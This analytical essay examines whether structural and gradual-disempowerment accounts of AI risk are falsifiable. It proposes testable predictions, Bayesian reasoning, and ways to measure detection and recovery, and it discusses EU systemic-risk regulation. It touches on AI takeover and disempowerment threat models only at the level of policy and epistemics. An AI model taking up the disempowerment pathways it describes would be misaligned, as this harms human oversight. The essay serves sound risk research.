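The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that a theory compatible with every possible observation is not scientific. One of his targets was Alfred Adler's psychology. If one man drowned a child and another risked his life to save one, a follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It argues that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they write partly to answer people who think their work is dangerous. A commenter replied that some dangerous behaviour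 may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little.

Barnett and colleagues do not discuss structural risk, but one could raise the same objection to the accumulative pathway. Its supporters can say that the erosion is hidden if nothing goes wrong for ten years, and that it caused the crisis if one comes.

Under probability theory, a major crisis and the absence of one cannot both be evidence that AI is eroding society's resilience. Suppose someone gives this hypothesis a 30% chance, and expects a major crisis within ten years with probability 40% if it is true and 10% if it is false. A crisis should then raise their confidence to 63%, and ten years without one should lower it to 22%. If ten years without a crisis would not lower their confidence at all, they must think a crisis is just as likely without erosion, and then a crisis cannot support the hypothesis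 either.

The absence of a crisis is only weak evidence that resilience is not eroding. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, densely linked banks survived most shocks, but in rare cases a shock could bring down nearly all of them. A better test would measure how long a society takes to recover from small shocks, which should increase before a crisis if the society is losing resilience. If hospitals restore normal service after computer failures just as quickly in 2030 as in 2026, that counts against the hypothesis for hospitals, whether or not a crisis has occurred.

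This gives gradual theories an advantage over theories of sudden takeover. A gradual process has intermediate stages, so supporters of gradual theories can make the predictions about earlier systems that Barnett and colleagues demand. They lose this advantage if they say that none of the stages would be visible.

### Setting priorities without a probability

A government dividing a budget needs to know how likely a danger is, or at least when it becomes urgent. Structural accounts rarely provide either. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure. They write a condition for safe coexistence with AI as an inequality, and admit that no one can test it directly without a scale.

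One proposal is to study narrower quantities, such as the chances of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time, stopping it once detected, and recovering if it causes a disruption. To estimate any of these, researchers have to specify the system, the period and what counts as success.

Such figures can guide some decisions even if nobody knows how often the danger arises. Suppose inspectors detect 60% of dangerous releases in time and stop 90% of those, which means they stop 54% of all dangerous releases. If they stopped every release they detected, that share would rise only to 60%. If they instead detected 90% and still stopped 90% of those, it would rise to 81%. Money should go to improving detection first, unless that costs far more than improving the ability to stop detected releases.

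This does not help a government choose between AI inspections and, for example, flood defences, because that choice depends on how often dangerous releases happen and how much damage they do. The objection is therefore right about comparisons between different dangers, but too sweeping if it means that no priority can be set without an overall probability.

### Letting decision-makers off

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more specific version of Shah's worry that "structural" sounds like an excuse. It points out that a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that only dozens of people control them. If their AI systems are loyal, why would these people compete so hard that they lose power themselves? An account that mentions only "competitive pressure" makes it easy to overlook that they could decide otherwise.

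The objection is strong against accounts of structural risk that never name specific actors. But having only a few actors does not remove the competitive pressure, because even two rivals can be in a prisoner's dilemma. It does make it easier to reach an agreement and to identify who refused one.

Words that assign blame have their own weakness. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger objected to the suggestion to say "recklessness" instead of "accidents". He argued that a researcher who does not feel reckless may conclude that the warning is about somebody else.

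Someone who calls a risk structural can avoid both problems by naming the smallest group that could change it. For the ten firms, that is either all ten together or one government that can make them train. McKeown's distinction between avoidable and deliberate injustice then helps determine what that group is responsible for.

### Later precision in other fields

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing in Lawfare, called structure a perspective. Their defenders can fairly reply that a perspective is useful or useless rather than true or false, but usefulness needs evidence too. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same descriptions of AI projects and ask only one group to examine incentives. If that group were no better than the other at predicting which projects later had serious incidents, the perspective would have failed to serve one of its main purposes.

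Defenders can also point to finance, where the concept of systemic risk came before good measures of it. Hacker and colleagues recount that the concept gained prominence after the Great Depression and reached policymakers most notably in the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. Indices such as CoVaR came into wide use only after the 2008 crisis. Even the EU's 2010 legal definition, a risk of disruption that could have "serious negative consequences", gives no threshold for "serious".

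Climate science is a weaker precedent. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about five or six degrees Celsius. Most current estimates are lower, but he started with a mechanism, a gas that could be measured and a numerical estimate that later researchers could correct. Structural accounts of AI risk often have a mechanism but no measurable quantity or numerical estimate.

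These precedents also leave out the vague concepts that failed. Biologists once explained life by a "vital force", but they never found a way to measure it and eventually dropped the idea. A vague concept may be at an early stage or a dead end, and its age does not show which.

### When disciplines measure different things

Precise measures of risk can conflict. Suppose a video platform changes its recommendations before an election so that people see 30% fewer unreliable posts. An engineer concludes that the risk to the election has fallen. A political scientist finds that voters' beliefs have not changed. A lawyer concludes that the risk to free expression has risen, because many of the posts were legal.

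Hacker and colleagues summarise what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the convergence problem: experts from different fields can each have good reasons for describing a systemic risk differently, even if their models contradict one another. Regulators and platforms then have no principled basis for choosing one account. Such disagreement is to be expected if, as Darius and colleagues argue, every systemic risk depends on its domain. They argue that a financial collapse, for example, involves interactions that probably do not occur elsewhere.

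This problem differs from vagueness because the engineer, the political scientist and the lawyer can each make a claim that evidence could refute. More evidence might show that one of them measured badly, but it would not determine how much free expression a safer election is worth.

Marsh and Loi (2025), in *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks*, propose accepting the disagreement. Researchers would study systemic risk however they found useful, and public bodies would collect and assess their methods. Regulators would judge whether a platform's assessment was good enough in a separate, more standardised process. A platform could choose its own measures but would have to justify them against the alternatives in the collection. Marsh and Loi fear that if regulators required one measure, platforms would improve that number instead of the service.

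The first systemic risk assessments gave regulators little to compare. Nineteen platforms and search engines published theirs in late 2024, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most were vague about their data, measures and methods. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) criticises the European Board's first report on such risks for not clearly connecting its sources to its claims and for covering only risks that have already materialised. The report therefore makes no predictions that later events could test.

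#### Who fills in the definition

According to ISD's *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (2026), lawmakers deliberately left the category open for platforms, researchers and others to define step by step. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the AI Act likewise builds in uncertainty instead of resolving it. This flexibility lets regulators respond to dangers nobody foresaw when the laws passed.

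Vagueness also gives power to whoever interprets the law. Hacker and colleagues report that Palumbo worries, on constitutional grounds, about how much political discretion the two laws give, and to whom. Financial regulators have fairly explicit mandates and indicators, but Palumbo fears that managing systemic risk under the newer laws has a weaker democratic basis.

For example, a platform must decide whether to hide misleading but legal posts to protect public debate. The company decides first, and the European Commission can press for a different decision, although elected lawmakers never settled the question. Since the *Meroni* case of 1958, EU courts have limited how far institutions can delegate wide discretion to balance conflicting aims. The courts have not yet ruled on how those limits apply to this kind of risk management.

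The issue now has practical consequences, since PPC Land's *Systemic risk* reports fines in 2026 for poor assessments. Marsh and Loi's proposal would make the regulator's reasoning easier to see and challenge. That answers part of Palumbo's worry, but it would not show that the regulator is the right body to make the choice.

### Three claims and what would count against them

Researchers can derive predictions from particular structural claims. The limits below are proposals, and others might choose different ones, but they have to choose them before they know the results.

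| Claim | What would count against it | Deadline | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition makes developers test less | They test for just as long after a rival's release as at other times | End of 2028 | Release dates are public, but companies hold most records of testing |
| Reliance on one model lets a single failure disrupt many sectors | At least five long outages occur, and none stops essential services in more than one sector | End of 2028 | EU financial firms report major computer incidents to supervisors, but coverage of other sectors is less complete |
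| As AI replaces labour, governments respond less to citizens | Responsiveness falls no further where labour's share of income falls most | End of 2031 | National accounts record labour's share, but responsiveness needs special studies |

**Competition.** The six companies that signed the White House accord would be a reasonable sample. If each releases four major models a year in 2027 and 2028, researchers will have 48 releases to compare. The claim predicts that outside testers will have at least a quarter less time with models released within 60 days of a rival's stronger model than with the rest. Auditors under the accord could collect the figures. Better tools may shorten testing for everyone, so researchers should compare releases from the same year.

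The claim about shared dependence comes from Hacker and colleagues, who warn that one model can underlie hundreds of services. An outage of four hours or more tests this claim in the same way as the exercise in which a hospital switches off its AI for a day, except that the outage is unplanned. Fewer than five such outages would be too few for a proper test. Outages are easier to handle than wrong answers from a model because staff notice them at once, so organisations that cope well with outages might still be vulnerable to errors.

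*Position*, a version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, holds that replacing human labour "can weaken" people's control over the institutions they depend on. The word "can" makes this claim consistent with no weakening at all. A testable version would predict that people's control will weaken where human labour is replaced.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) measured government responsiveness in the United States by comparing 1,779 proposed policy changes with surveys of what the public wanted and checking which ones the government adopted. Researchers could do the same in twenty rich democracies for the years before and after 2026. It would count against the claim if countries where labour's share fell by at least three percentage points had no greater decline in responsiveness than other countries.

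The study can test the theory only if labour's share of income falls somewhere. If it falls and governments remain as responsive to citizens as before, people might still lose influence once AI does nearly all the work. But that loss would be sudden, and the theory predicts a gradual one.

### Rewriting an untestable claim

The forum post *What we're missing* says it is prudent to assume that advanced AI will bring "unforeseen structural risks", which "may hold catastrophic consequences". No observation could count against this, because a century without catastrophe would be compatible with "may", and nobody can list unforeseen risks in advance.

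One can, however, record what people have foreseen by a certain date. The MIT AI Risk Repository, with its 1,725 risks, is a convenient record. A testable version of the claim would be:

> By the end of 2036, AI will contribute to at least one event that causes more than $100 billion in losses, that no single company or government could have made much less likely, and that two of three independent reviewers cannot match to any risk in the repository as it stood on 1 January 2027.

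The reviewers should use the individual risks rather than the repository's 24 subdomains, because almost any event would fit under a heading as broad as "competitive dynamics".

Supporters and sceptics can then assign probabilities to the claim. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a supporter gives the claim 30% and a sceptic gives it 5%, they score 0.09 and 0.0025 if the event doesn't occur, and 0.49 and about 0.90 if it does. One result would prove little, but average scores over many such claims would show whose judgement deserves more trust.

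The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it needs a deadline and a damage threshold to be testable. Its author could fairly say that a catastrophe in 2040, or one that cost $80 billion, would still have mattered.

### Where the single-actor test gives no clear answer

The single-actor test gives a fairly clear answer for an outage. If one provider's failure stops services in several sectors, that provider could have prevented it by running a more reliable system, so the outage is not structural.

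The answer is less clear for competition between developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team's switch to complete safety reduced the chance of disaster only slightly if its rival did not react, but greatly if the rival did. The risk is therefore structural only if the rival does not react.

Whether disempowerment can be prevented depends on who is trying to prevent it and for how long. A rich government could probably protect its own citizens' influence for ten years by limiting which decisions AI may make, but perhaps not for fifty. A small country might not be able to afford such limits.

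The test also doesn't specify how close "about the same" has to be. In Critch's flash war, the risk halves if one country has a perfect warning system. Some would call that a large change, while others would stress that the remaining danger is still intolerable.

A usable claim about structural risk has to specify in advance who changes what, what others do, and how much the chance of a given outcome changes by a given date, so that critics can dispute each part. For example, someone might claim that if one of the five largest developers added three months of testing to every release from 2027, and the others kept to their plans, the chance of a catastrophic failure by 2035 would fall by less than a tenth.

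Even so, nobody can observe both what happens when the developer tests for longer and what happens when it does not. Economists who face this problem compare many similar firms, some of which changed their behaviour while others did not. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they all watch one another, so researchers have few such comparisons to make.
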